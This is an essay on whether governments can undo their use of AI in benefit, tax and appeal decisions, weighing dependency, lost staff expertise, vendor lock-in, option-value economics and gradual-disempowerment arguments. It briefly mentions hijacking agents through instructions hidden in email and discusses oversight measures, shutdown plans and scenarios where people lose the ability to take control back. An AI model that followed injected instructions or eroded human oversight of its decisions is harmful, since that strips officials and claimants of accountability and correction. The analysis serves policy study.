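# Can governments reverse the use of AI in their decisions and restore human judgement and accountability?

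## What would it mean to reverse a government's use of AI?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) in deciding who receives a benefit, which tax returns to check and which appeals succeed. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* (2025) defines AI broadly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Some of these systems are scoring models that find patterns in past cases. Others are large language models, which write and summarise text. The newest are agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little human direction.

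Officials often adopt AI systems on the assumption that they can take the work back if it goes badly. Reversal means moving from decisions that AI makes or shapes to decisions that officials make and answer for. Besides switching off the program, this requires people to do the work it did and someone to answer for what it did while it was running.

Much of what a government might want to reverse is older than chatbots. *Super intelligence at Social Security*, a US Social Security Administration web page named after the agency's current term for AI, says the agency has used the technology for more than 20 years. British law has let computers decide benefit claims since the late 1990s.

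### One claim, from application to appeal

Americans who can no longer work because of illness apply to a Social Security field office, which checks whether they meet the non-medical conditions. A state agency then gathers the medical evidence and makes the first decision. Rejected applicants can ask for a reconsideration and then, according to slides from the US National Academies, appeal to an administrative law judge, a federal official who hears such cases. An Appeals Council can review the judge's ruling. About 2.2 million claims enter this process each year. In the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), a task force of benefits lawyers, disability advocates and technologists listed the software now used in this process.

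One applicant's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, most of them in no fixed format. Some state examiners use an AI program called IMAGEN, which organises the records and highlights what it rates as key evidence. The examiner still decides, but the software determines what the examiner sees first, and a hurried examiner may never open a page that IMAGEN failed to highlight. At the hearing stage, another program, Insight, searches judges' draft decisions for weaknesses and inconsistencies.

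AI can also score a claim before anyone has studied it. Social Security uses predictive models to pick out applications for faster review, which helps those applicants. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses scores to look for claims that may be wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department was testing a model in November 2026 that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review by staff. Staff make every decision that follows, but being reviewed is a burden even for a claimant who has done nothing wrong, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of these reviews turn up a payment error. The department also analysed an earlier model that flagged requests for advance payments. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, that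 model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although officials found those referrals less likely to be correct.

Some systems go further and recommend a decision. Nevada's employment agency has bought a Google tool for appeals over unemployment benefits for $2.6 million. A state employee called a referee still hears each appeal. The tool then reviews the evidence and the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must sign. Officials told The Nevada Independent, for its article *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, that the tool drafts a ruling in five minutes, while a person takes between ten minutes and several hours, and that checking the draft adds 10 to 30 minutes. The contract requires the tool to produce results that state workers judge correct nine times in ten. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong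 Nevada law and missed some of the documents, but the agency's director said these faults had been fixed. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned that reviewers might trust the drafts too much. This tendency, called automation bias, is a known weakness of human oversight, the practice of having a person review or override a machine's output.

The law sometimes lets a computer make the decision itself. Section 2 of Britain's *Social Security Act 1998* allows a benefit decision to be made by an official or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Services Australia, the national benefits agency, works under a similar provision.

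Agents can join all these steps. The US Internal Revenue Service is piloting one for suspected fraud. An official there told FedScoop (*IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*) that the agent should review a taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and hand that case to an employee to decide. The employee would make the judgement, but only after machine-learning models had flagged the return and the agent had summarised the reply. An error at either step would therefore reach the employee as part of the case.

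What a government would have to reverse depends on where in this sequence it uses AI. Giving up a summarising tool means that staff need more hours for reading, whereas an agency that gives up an automated decision-maker needs people who know how to make those decisions.

### Judgement, accountability and legitimacy

Judgement is discretion applied to a particular case. Suppose a disability applicant has almost no medical records. The person may be healthy, or may have been uninsured or homeless and unable to see a doctor. No rule settles which is true, so an examiner has to work it out from the rest of the file and perhaps a telephone call. People who want a human to decide usually have this kind of work in mind.

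Human judgement also has a poor record for consistency. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that for many years some Social Security judges granted 10% of the appeals before them while others granted 90%. The Social Security Administration narrowed the gap partly by analysing data on the judges' decisions. A government that returned to human decisions and abandoned every analytical tool might bring back some of that inconsistency.

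Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A judge can correct an examiner's refusal, and an agency head must answer to the legislature. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that a human reviewer at the end of the process no longer ensures this. Designers and officials make the important choices earlier, such as what the system should optimise and which data it may use, when they build and authorise it. A reviewer can approve one output after another without seeing the weightings behind them. Santoro's main illustration is an invented city platform that continuously adjusts policing, power prices and repairs, and the argument is strongest for systems of that kind. It applies less clearly to a benefit claim, which still has a file, a decision date and a route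 of appeal. But it fits the British referral model fairly well, because an appeal against a benefit decision cannot challenge the choice of whom to investigate.

Legitimacy can refer either to whether public authority is rightful, meaning that the government had lawful and fair grounds for what it did, or to whether people accept that authority as rightful. The public may support an unlawful system or widely distrust a lawful one.

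### Five things that may need restoring

When people speak of taking decisions back from AI they may mean any of the following.

1. Control over the tool: officials can see what the system is doing, change it and stop it.
2. The ability to decide without it, or fallback capacity: the agency has the trained staff, procedures, records and money to handle cases itself.
3. Accountability, for new decisions and for those the system has already shaped.
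4. Public acceptance of the agency's decisions.
5. The position of people already harmed: they get back the money, care or good name that they lost, so far as anyone can give it back.

Restoring one of these does not restore the others. In Arkansas and Idaho, algorithms replaced nurses in assessing how much home care disabled people needed, and some people lost between 20% and 50% of their care. Courts restored control by ordering a halt, but they could not undo the harm to patients' health. In a 2026 commentary, Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and Stojmenova Duh, a former digital minister of Slovenia, point out that some patients had by then suffered medical complications that proper care would have prevented.

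A government can be held accountable for its use of AI without the harm being repaired. Dutch authorities, with the help of a risk model, wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal led to the government's resignation. The resignation did not give families back the homes they had lost, or undo the years apart for more than 2,000 children whom the state had taken into care. In Australia, a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, examined the Robodebt scheme, which had pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for supposed debts. The inquiry produced a public explanation, but too late for the mothers who testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

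Other combinations are possible. An agency might keep enough capable examiners but never tell people why its old system refused them. Citizens might be content with a fast automated service that nobody is accountable for, until it fails them. Unlike the rest of the list, the position of people already harmed may be partly beyond any government's power to restore. A promise to correct mistakes later is worth less when the harm they cause can't be fully undone.

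### Withdrawal, replacement and reversal

Withdrawal means no longer using a particular system, whatever replaces it. In one small example, Nevada's employment agency had also planned to use AI for invoicing but dropped the project when the benefits fell short of what was promised. Because nothing depended on the tool yet, the agency did not have to rebuild anything.

Replacement means switching to another AI system or supplier without returning decisions to humans. The Pentagon's removal of Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, resulted from a dispute with that company while the department was adopting AI from other suppliers. A headline about a government "dropping" an AI system could mean withdrawal alone, replacement or reversal, but officials resume making the decisions only in a reversal.

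The right to stop using a system also differs from the ability to do without it. The British Act of 1998 permits decisions by an official or by a computer, so ministers need no new law to hand every automated benefit decision back to officials. That right is of little use, however, if the department has not kept enough officials to make the decisions.

Suppose, for example, that an office receives 1,000 appeals a month, and each takes a referee two hours without AI and half an hour with it. Adopting the tool cuts the referee time the office needs from 2,000 hours a month to 500. If the office lets the spare referees go and later switches the tool off, the remaining 500 hours cover only 250 appeals, and the backlog grows by 750 every month. The office still has the authority to stop using the tool, but it has reached dependency, a state in which it can no longer do its work acceptably without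 the system.

Many agencies have so little spare capacity that losing even a modest AI reading aid would make their work noticeably harder. Social Security's pending initial disability claims rose from 523,000 in 2017 to 1.216 million in July 2024, and the average wait for a first decision grew from 110 days to 231. The National Academy of Social Insurance's task force blames understaffing and high turnover, and warns that AI will not fix either.

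PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, a 2026 trade-press article, reports that more than half of US federal agencies intend to pilot AI agents, but fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting one down. Such a procedure would give an agency control over the tool, but it would not settle who does the work after the tool is shut down.

None of this by itself makes delegation permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate can still recover if they retain effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The paper concerns far more extreme outcomes than a backlog of appeals, but the same condition applies to government agencies, and someone can check whether a particular agency meets it.

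### How far adoption had gone by 2026

In the OECD's 2023 survey of digital government, 70% of the countries covered had used AI to improve internal processes and 33% had used it to design or carry out policy. The best recent count for a single democracy is Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), based on the inventories that US agencies must publish. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, up 69% in a year and five times the number in 2023. Of the uses with a stated stage of development, nearly 60% were still pilots or not yet in operation, so they should still be easy to withdraw.

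The agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, meaning that the output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects. The year before, under the Biden administration's rules, a system had only to "significantly influence" the outcome. The change matters for reversal because a system that summarises a file or ranks cases can influence a decision without being its principal basis. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

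Agencies left out some of the required information about testing, monitoring, appeals and other safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation. These gaps may make it hard to establish later whom a system harmed. Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies described the development, so people outside government may hold much of the knowledge of how these systems work. The inventories have major limitations. Agencies compile them themselves and interpret the categories differently, the Defense Department is exempt, and the lists don't show how many decisions each use affects.

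No democracy in these figures has set a target like that of the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies whose residents cannot vote the government out. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The Dubai Media Office's statement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and calls AI the government's "executive partner". The government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless and particularly object to measuring a ministry's performance by speed.

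The plan has moved quickly. By September, 32 AI advisors were assessing the likely effects of proposals before the Cabinet, the Dubai Media Office reported. In November the Cabinet approved a strategy for agents across government and a shared platform to run them, and 17 outside partners signed up, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). The services that already run this way are mostly routine. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, gives examples from individual emirates, such as renewing a trade licence or connecting electricity and water, which seldom require much judgement. Tax auditing, for which the federal government has also launched an agent, requires more.

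Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, told an audience in Dubai that officials had mapped every service and ruled out about 30% of them because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* reports that every federal AI agent must also connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions for continuous audit. If the tower works as described, it gives the government a good deal of control over its tools. In its April statement, the government promised to train all federal employees to master AI, but it did not commit to keeping them able to do the work without it.

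## Why do some argue that governments should adopt AI now and correct mistakes later?

People who want governments to adopt AI early argue that delay keeps claimants in long queues and leaves government further behind the companies it is supposed to regulate. They accept that mistakes are inevitable, but think officials can find and correct them along the way.

Lizka Vaintrob gives the fullest version of the argument in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Vaintrob wants the US federal government to use more AI, partly out of worry about catastrophic risks from the technology.

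### What a slow government loses

When Vaintrob wrote, private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left civilian agencies even further behind. Technical staff are scarce in government, procurement is slow, and officials who try something new take a risk for little reward. If AI progress accelerates, a government that stays the same number of years behind will face a growing gap in ability. Federal agencies have listed many more AI uses since Vaintrob wrote, but the number of uses doesn't show whether they have caught up.

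The gap matters to Vaintrob because AI companies and their systems could start taking consequential actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise. A government without experienced staff would also struggle to oversee its suppliers or compare their products, which gives those suppliers more influence over it. Power may also shift within the state towards the bodies that adopt AI first, because they can take on more work.

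Vaintrob also argues that adopting AI slowly now makes a rushed adoption more likely later. Pressure to automate keeps building, and then a crisis or a conspicuous failure leads agencies to cut corners on testing and security. By then, fewer companies may be selling the best models, which would weaken the government's bargaining power, and the models may be more capable and more dangerous to deploy carelessly. An agency that starts early has time to build expertise and test its systems repeatedly. A rushed agency would presumably also be the least likely to keep its old procedures running, which would make its use of AI harder to reverse.

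Vaintrob accepts that early adoption has serious risks. Whoever controls a government's AI systems might lock in behaviour that is very hard to change, and automated military processes might escalate a conflict. Even steady adoption could backfire if it gives decision-makers an appetite for more automation than the government can safely handle. The essay therefore rejects a general push for either speed or caution, and sorts its recommendations into three groups:

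- Some measures would help both adoption and safety. The government would hire technical staff, simplify procurement and modernise its data systems.
- Others mainly reduce risk. Vaintrob prefers a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow, because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis. They include in-house testing of advanced models, red lines for unsafe uses, and crisis plans with backup systems and qualified staff who can step in when automation fails.
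- The remaining measures mainly speed up adoption. They concentrate on key agencies, such as the Treasury and the bodies responsible for AI security, and on uses that will still matter as AI improves. Loud general advocacy might only lead agencies to buy weak tools.

Vaintrob also plans for two scenarios in which adoption stays slow. In the first, the federal government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective. Vaintrob would prepare for this by setting up independent auditors, supporting governance institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and working on safety directly with AI companies. In the second, a crisis or a sudden change of priorities leads to late, hurried adoption. For this, Vaintrob would set up emergency teams of experts whom agencies can borrow, and prepare protocols and tools in advance.

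Qualified staff who can step in provide a fallback, so this programme is more cautious than "adopt now, fix it later" suggests. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts more weight on speed. The institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, warns that the government may fall too far behind private companies to do work that only it can do, such as assessing how AI systems affect national security. Federal salaries stop at about $250,000, while the institute puts median pay for software engineers in the industry at over $500,000. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models for the US government, had received $30 million since 2024, compared with more than $330 million for its British counterpart.

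The institute adds that some agencies have delayed or abandoned AI agents because they have no clear rules for running them securely. It accepts that some of their fears are legitimate, since an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an ordinary email. It recommends guidance matched to the stakes of each use, so that agencies stop "defaulting to inaction". The ability to withdraw a system is not among the institute's three priorities, which are talent, adoption and foresight.

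The OECD counts "risks of inaction" among the five kinds of risk that AI poses for governments. Governments that delay miss out on savings and better services, and a government that cannot use the technology may also struggle to regulate it. Fear of getting AI wrong can block even uses with high benefits and little risk. But the OECD finds only weak evidence that whole organisations become more productive when AI makes individual workers more productive, so governments may lose less by waiting than advocates of early adoption assume.

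### The record of human decisions

A fair test of an AI system compares it with the officials it would assist or replace, and their record is mixed. US disability claimants, for example, face long waits and inconsistent rulings. If a claimant's health worsens or they lose their home while waiting, no later decision can undo that harm. Keeping the existing process can therefore have irreversible effects too.

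Human decisions can be biased too, and the OECD points out that AI systems trained on human data reflect the attitudes in that data. People tend to lose trust in an AI system after seeing it fail once, but are more forgiving when a person makes a similar mistake. Public anger over an AI failure is therefore a poor guide to whether officials would have done better.

This is a good reason to use AI where it outperforms officials, but it doesn't show that a given system will do so. A faulty model can also repeat the same error in every case across a country, far beyond the cases that one unusually harsh judge would hear.

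### What the option to wait is worth

Whether governments should adopt AI now and correct mistakes later depends on how hard the mistakes are to correct. Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop wilderness that nobody could restore afterwards. The classic paper is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974).

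The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the value of waiting with the example of a forest. Clearing it for farmland brings a fairly predictable income. The benefits of keeping it are uncertain, because no one knows whether its species contain valuable genetic information. An owner who waits can still clear the forest next year, but clearing it is irreversible. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when clearing looks better on average today. Quasi-option value is the expected gain from waiting, compared with the best commitment available now. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this value depends on the decision-maker learning something during the delay and still being free to act on it.

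The same reasoning applies to an agency considering an AI system over ten years. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of bringing a net benefit of 10 a year and a 20% chance of causing a net loss of 30 a year. The agency learns which it is after the first year. These numbers are invented, and the calculation weights every year equally.

If the agency adopts now, the first year is worth 2 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). There is an 80% chance that the system is good and brings 90 over the next nine years, which adds 72 to the average. If the system is bad, the agency loses C by reversing the adoption, which subtracts 0.2C. The total is 74 − 0.2C. If reversal is impossible, the agency averages 2 a year for all ten years, for a total of 20.

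| Choice | The agency also learns by waiting | The agency learns only by using the system |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, reversal costs C | 74 − 0.2C | 74 − 0.2C |
| Adopt now, reversal impossible | 20 | 20 |
| Hold off | 72 | 0 |

Suppose first that the agency would learn whether the system is good without adopting it, perhaps by watching another country use the same system. It can then wait a year and adopt only if the system is good, which is worth 72. Adopting now adds the first year's gain of 2 but carries a one-in-five chance of having to pay C, so it is better only if C is below 10, the amount a good system earns in a year. If reversal is impossible, waiting is worth 72 and adopting now is worth 20. The difference of 52 is the quasi-option value.

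Nine more years of a bad system would cost 270, so an agency would never pay more than that to reverse its adoption. If reversal costs 270, adopting now is worth 20, the same as if reversal were impossible. When stopping costs that much in practice, a legal right to stop adds nothing to the value of adopting.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD's chapter gives the example of climate policy, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows warming to continue. Let K stand for any further loss from waiting a year, beyond the lost benefits already counted. Adopting now is then better if C is below 10 + 5K, so a K of 10 raises the limit from 10 to 60. Vaintrob in effect argues that K is large, because a slow government loses its ability to oversee AI and risks a rushed adoption later. The essay gives reasons for this but doesn't estimate K.

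*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models AI adoption by companies and finds no general rule that fast progress in AI should make them deploy faster or wait longer. Fast progress makes AI more valuable, but it may not make today's system more valuable if the buyer cannot adapt it to later advances. A company with a large deployment may be ahead of its rivals, or it may have committed too early to the wrong design. The same caution applies to governments that measure their progress by the number of AI systems in use.

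### When only use reveals the harm

The case for adopting early is much stronger if the only way to learn whether a system works is to use it. In that case, the agency in the example learns nothing and gains nothing by waiting, while adoption is worth at least 20, so adopting is better even if it is irreversible.

Economists disagree about how society learns about AI's risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that this learning happens as time passes, and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that regulators may discover harms only through real use. In Gans's two-period model, AI brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, damage d that exceeds the benefit. If officials can reverse adoption freely, full adoption is worthwhile whenever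 b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is positive, where δ is the weight they give to the second period. The last term is the expected benefit of continuing with a system that has proved harmless, and it can outweigh an expected loss in the first period. Even a fairly pessimistic government might therefore adopt AI to learn whether it is harmful.

That conclusion is weaker if adoption can't be reversed. If a bad system in the worked example cost 50 a year instead of 30, the average year would be worth −2 and irreversible adoption would be worth −20, so the agency should refuse. But if it could reverse the adoption for less than 350, it should still adopt, because it would learn in the first year whether to continue. Gans likewise finds that when adoption is irreversible, an optimistic government should be more cautious if it expects to learn something than if it expects to learn nothing.

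Government agencies can learn both from testing AI before they adopt it and from using it afterwards. Nevada's tests on old appeals exposed faults in its drafting tool before any claimant depended on it. But such tests can't fully show how referees will behave after months of signing drafts, or how claimants will respond. Gans argues more generally that laboratory tests can miss effects that appear once people change their behaviour. A government can also learn from other countries' mistakes, but some country has to adopt the technology first.

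Some harms come to light as an agency uses a system more widely, while others appear only with time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning about both and assume that nobody can scale the technology back. They recommend that regulators cap how fast its use may grow and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, favour a closed trial for some systems before officials release or withdraw them.

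All these models add up gains and losses across society, which hides who gains and who loses. A faster service may benefit most claimants a little while a few lose care or income they needed. The agency learns something from the first year of a bad system, but those few people are harmed in the process.

### The objection from dependency

Vaintrob's essay drew sharp criticism in an online discussion among people who also worry about catastrophic AI risk. For reversal, the most important objection was that a government which depends on AI will hesitate to restrict it, because doing so would disrupt its own work. The critic compared AI to Microsoft Office. If Office turned out to be dangerous, governments would find it harder to ban because so much of their work runs on it.

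Vaintrob shared the worry but thought that abstaining would be worse, because a government that doesn't use AI will either govern it ineffectively or leave that to private companies. Suppliers also have most influence over a government that has no expertise of its own or only one provider. Another participant suggested that a government that uses Microsoft Office probably understands its benefits and drawbacks better than one that doesn't. These replies make a reasonable case that using AI builds knowledge, but they don't address how hard it would be to stop.

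The critic also saw no evidence that gradual adoption is much safer than a rapid scale-up. Vaintrob called this one of the essay's more secure points but did not defend it further. Asked why a conspicuous failure would make agencies want more AI, Vaintrob gave the example of a foreign hack that embarrasses an administration into modernising quickly. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how likely such a rush is or whether early adoption would prevent one.

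They also disagreed about what holds back good AI regulation. The critic thought that governments lack the will to regulate more than they lack the competence, and that depending on AI would weaken their will further. Vaintrob answered that regulation needs both. The critic added that a more capable government can also do more harm, since governments don't always act in the public's interest. Vaintrob agreed, but thought that a government unable to govern AI was the greater danger.

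The worked example uses a fixed cost of reversal, C, but if the dependency objection is right, C grows with use as staff leave and an agency rebuilds its work around the system. A reversal that would have been cheap after one year may be unaffordable by the time a slow-moving harm is discovered. According to the OECD, US federal policy requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing any high-impact system that performs inadequately. Such a plan keeps C low only if it provides people to take over the work. Vaintrob's backup staff could do so, but they cost money every year, and an agency that adopted AI to save on salaries has an obvious reason to cut them.

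## Why might delegation to AI become hard to undo?

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma of control, now also called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Gans's point that some harms appear only through use corresponds to the first half of the dilemma. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would help much, and advised decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes they could detect and correct at little expense.

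Whether government AI fits the second half depends on what happens inside agencies as they use it.

### What changes inside an agency

In the earlier example of an office that receives 1,000 appeals a month, an AI tool cuts the referee time needed from 2,000 hours to 500. If each referee works 150 hours a month, the office needed 14 referees before the tool and needs four now.

The ten referees who leave take their expertise with them, such as knowing which employers keep unreliable records and how the office has treated seasonal workers. New referees usually learn this from the people they replace. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that AI breaks this handover because when a machine replaces a person, there is no successor to teach. The four remaining referees still have the knowledge, but they spend their days checking drafts. Once they retire, the office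 may have nobody who has ever decided an appeal without starting from a draft.

Human skills can start to be lost before an AI tool works well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people expect machines to take over a job, so fewer of them train for it and employers invest less in teaching it, which makes automation more necessary. The paper describes this for the economy as a whole and doesn't measure it. A government agency could do the same by freezing recruitment as soon as it signs a contract for an AI tool.

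Next, the money that paid the ten referees stops being available. Their salaries count as savings in the first year, but in the next budget round the finance ministry lowers the agency's allocation, or the agency spends the money on something else. To bring the referees back, the agency must then request new funding and justify it while the existing system is still clearing appeals on time.

Public budgets often work this way, but the effect has rarely been measured for AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) offers a parallel from the US federal budget that did not involve AI. By Sahoo's count, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the financial crisis ended. The figures are inconsistent, however. Sahoo puts the 2007 amount at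 about 86% of all federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, which makes $150 billion closer to 5%.

Delegation to AI may become hard to undo when a government office rebuilds its work around the tool. The office redesigns its appeal form to suit the software, and clerks stop preparing files for a human reader. The supplier stores case notes in its own format. To stop using the tool, the office would then have to pay to end the contract, recover the data and redesign the forms. Older government software has created the same kind of lock-in.

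Principal-agent theory, which political scientists and economists use to study delegation, explains how governments can lose control over tasks they give to AI. In this theory, a principal, such as a ministry, gives a task to an agent that it cannot fully observe. The standard model assumes that the principal has the stronger bargaining position and can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that governments often lack this position with AI, because outside vendors, standard products and existing infrastructure constrain the terms. Once AI has replaced human expertise, lost capability and sunk costs also make it harder to renegotiate or take the task back.

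Wuttke and colleagues expect a "failure by success", in which a system saves time, so the government uses it more widely, and the loss of control becomes apparent only later. This would explain how an agency might become dependent on AI without ever choosing to. But their experiment tests how the British public reacts to descriptions of dependency, and they leave the question of whether governments are actually becoming dependent to future policy research.

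AI also affects what officials notice. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI with the court officials of imperial China. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. An AI system that finds the evidence and drafts the ruling has a similar influence over the official who signs it.

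If a government's AI failures stay hidden, the public is unlikely to ask for a reversal. Niu looked for signs of this in data on many countries from 2016 to 2024. Countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that these administrations may handle failures internally before the public sees them. They may also have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents cannot show which explanation is right.

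Finally, the caseload may grow, because faster rulings might encourage more people to appeal and chatbots make appeals easier to write. Suppose the office now receives 3,000 appeals a month. Deciding them takes 1,500 hours, or ten referees, with the tool and 6,000 hours, or 40 referees, without it. Even if the office had kept all 14 of its original staff, they could decide only about a third of the appeals without the tool. An agency can therefore lose the ability to return to human decisions even if it never cuts staff.

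Kulveit and colleagues suggest that laws could also become more complex if AI helps to draft and interpret them, until people need AI to follow them. For example, software could easily apply a benefit with hundreds of interacting rates that no official could work out by hand. This is speculative, but an agency can check the simpler claim about volume by recording how many cases it decides each year and how long a sample of them would take without the AI system.

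### Faster rivals and better machines

A government may also keep an AI system because its rivals use one. Suppose an air-defence command loses confidence in the software that ranks incoming threats. If the command returns the task to human staff while its adversary keeps using AI, it may react too slowly to a real attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this pressure would force governments, through a series of decisions that each seem sensible, to rely on automated defence systems.

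Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same process in the economy. AI speeds up operations, and then people need more AI to keep pace. Eventually essential infrastructure and markets can't run without it, and people have lost the skills to take over. They call this "irreversible entanglement" and compare it to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption. They present no data for any of these steps. The grid comparison also supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, since shutting off a grid would be very disruptive but not impossible, and a society can replace parts of it while the rest keeps running.

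Competition matters much more in some agencies than in others. If armed forces or cyber-defence teams slow down, their opponents benefit. A tax authority is in a similar position if companies use AI to find loopholes. No adversary gains when a benefits office takes longer over a claim, so the pressure to keep using AI there comes from queues and budgets, which a government has more power to change.

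Delegation may become harder to undo in every agency as AI improves, because officials who stay exactly as good as before can still look worse by comparison each year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

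The trend is fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed it to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. There is more dispute over how far the trend applies to everyday work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier and AI handles much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest.

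Government decisions often require judgement, which METR finds harder for AI than coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding a disability claim with almost no medical records is probably more like these tasks than like coding, because there is no answer key.

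AI may improve fastest at the parts of an official's job that are easiest to measure, such as reading files and drafting rulings. An agency that compares officials with AI on minutes per case will find officials falling further behind each year, even if they still make better decisions in the hardest cases.

When an AI system fails, an agency can recruit and train people to take over the system's decisions, or it can buy a newer model. Because models keep improving, the newer one will probably be better than the one that failed. The agency then replaces the system after each failure, and may never seriously consider returning the decisions to people.

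### States that need their citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from agencies to whole states. They argue that governments serve people partly because people vote, and partly because states depend on them to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and staff the offices that carry out the law. This dependence gives citizens influence even in countries without fair elections; for example, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse to carry out an order.

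AI could weaken each of these ties. If machines produce most of the wealth, the state can fund itself by taxing AI companies and has less reason to invest in its people. If machines do much of the policing, there are fewer officers who could refuse orders. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Citizens who wanted human decisions back would then have less power to insist on them.

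The best evidence for this comes from "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income. Research on these countries suggests that governments can become less responsive when they don't need to tax their people. The parallel is useful, but it doesn't show that the effect is inevitable. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, and its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Existing institutions may therefore protect citizens better than the argument implies, at least if they are strong before the money arrives.

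Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice the growing reliance on AI and still struggle to stop it, because the pressures behind it reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can use their wealth to influence government policy and public opinion, which makes resistance harder. They also expect any country that limits AI on its own to fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues describe how these pressures would work but don't estimate their strength.

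Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard of proof. They count delegation as permanent disempowerment only once people have lost every realistic means of recovery, and they don't treat evidence for one step in the process as evidence for the next. By that standard, governments' current use of AI is evidence only for the start of the process. Agencies are delegating more work, but most uses listed in the US federal inventories are still pilots or not yet in operation.

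Hartzog and Silbey, who teach law at Boston University, are more pessimistic, and their argument doesn't depend on future AI. They call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They say AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from each other.

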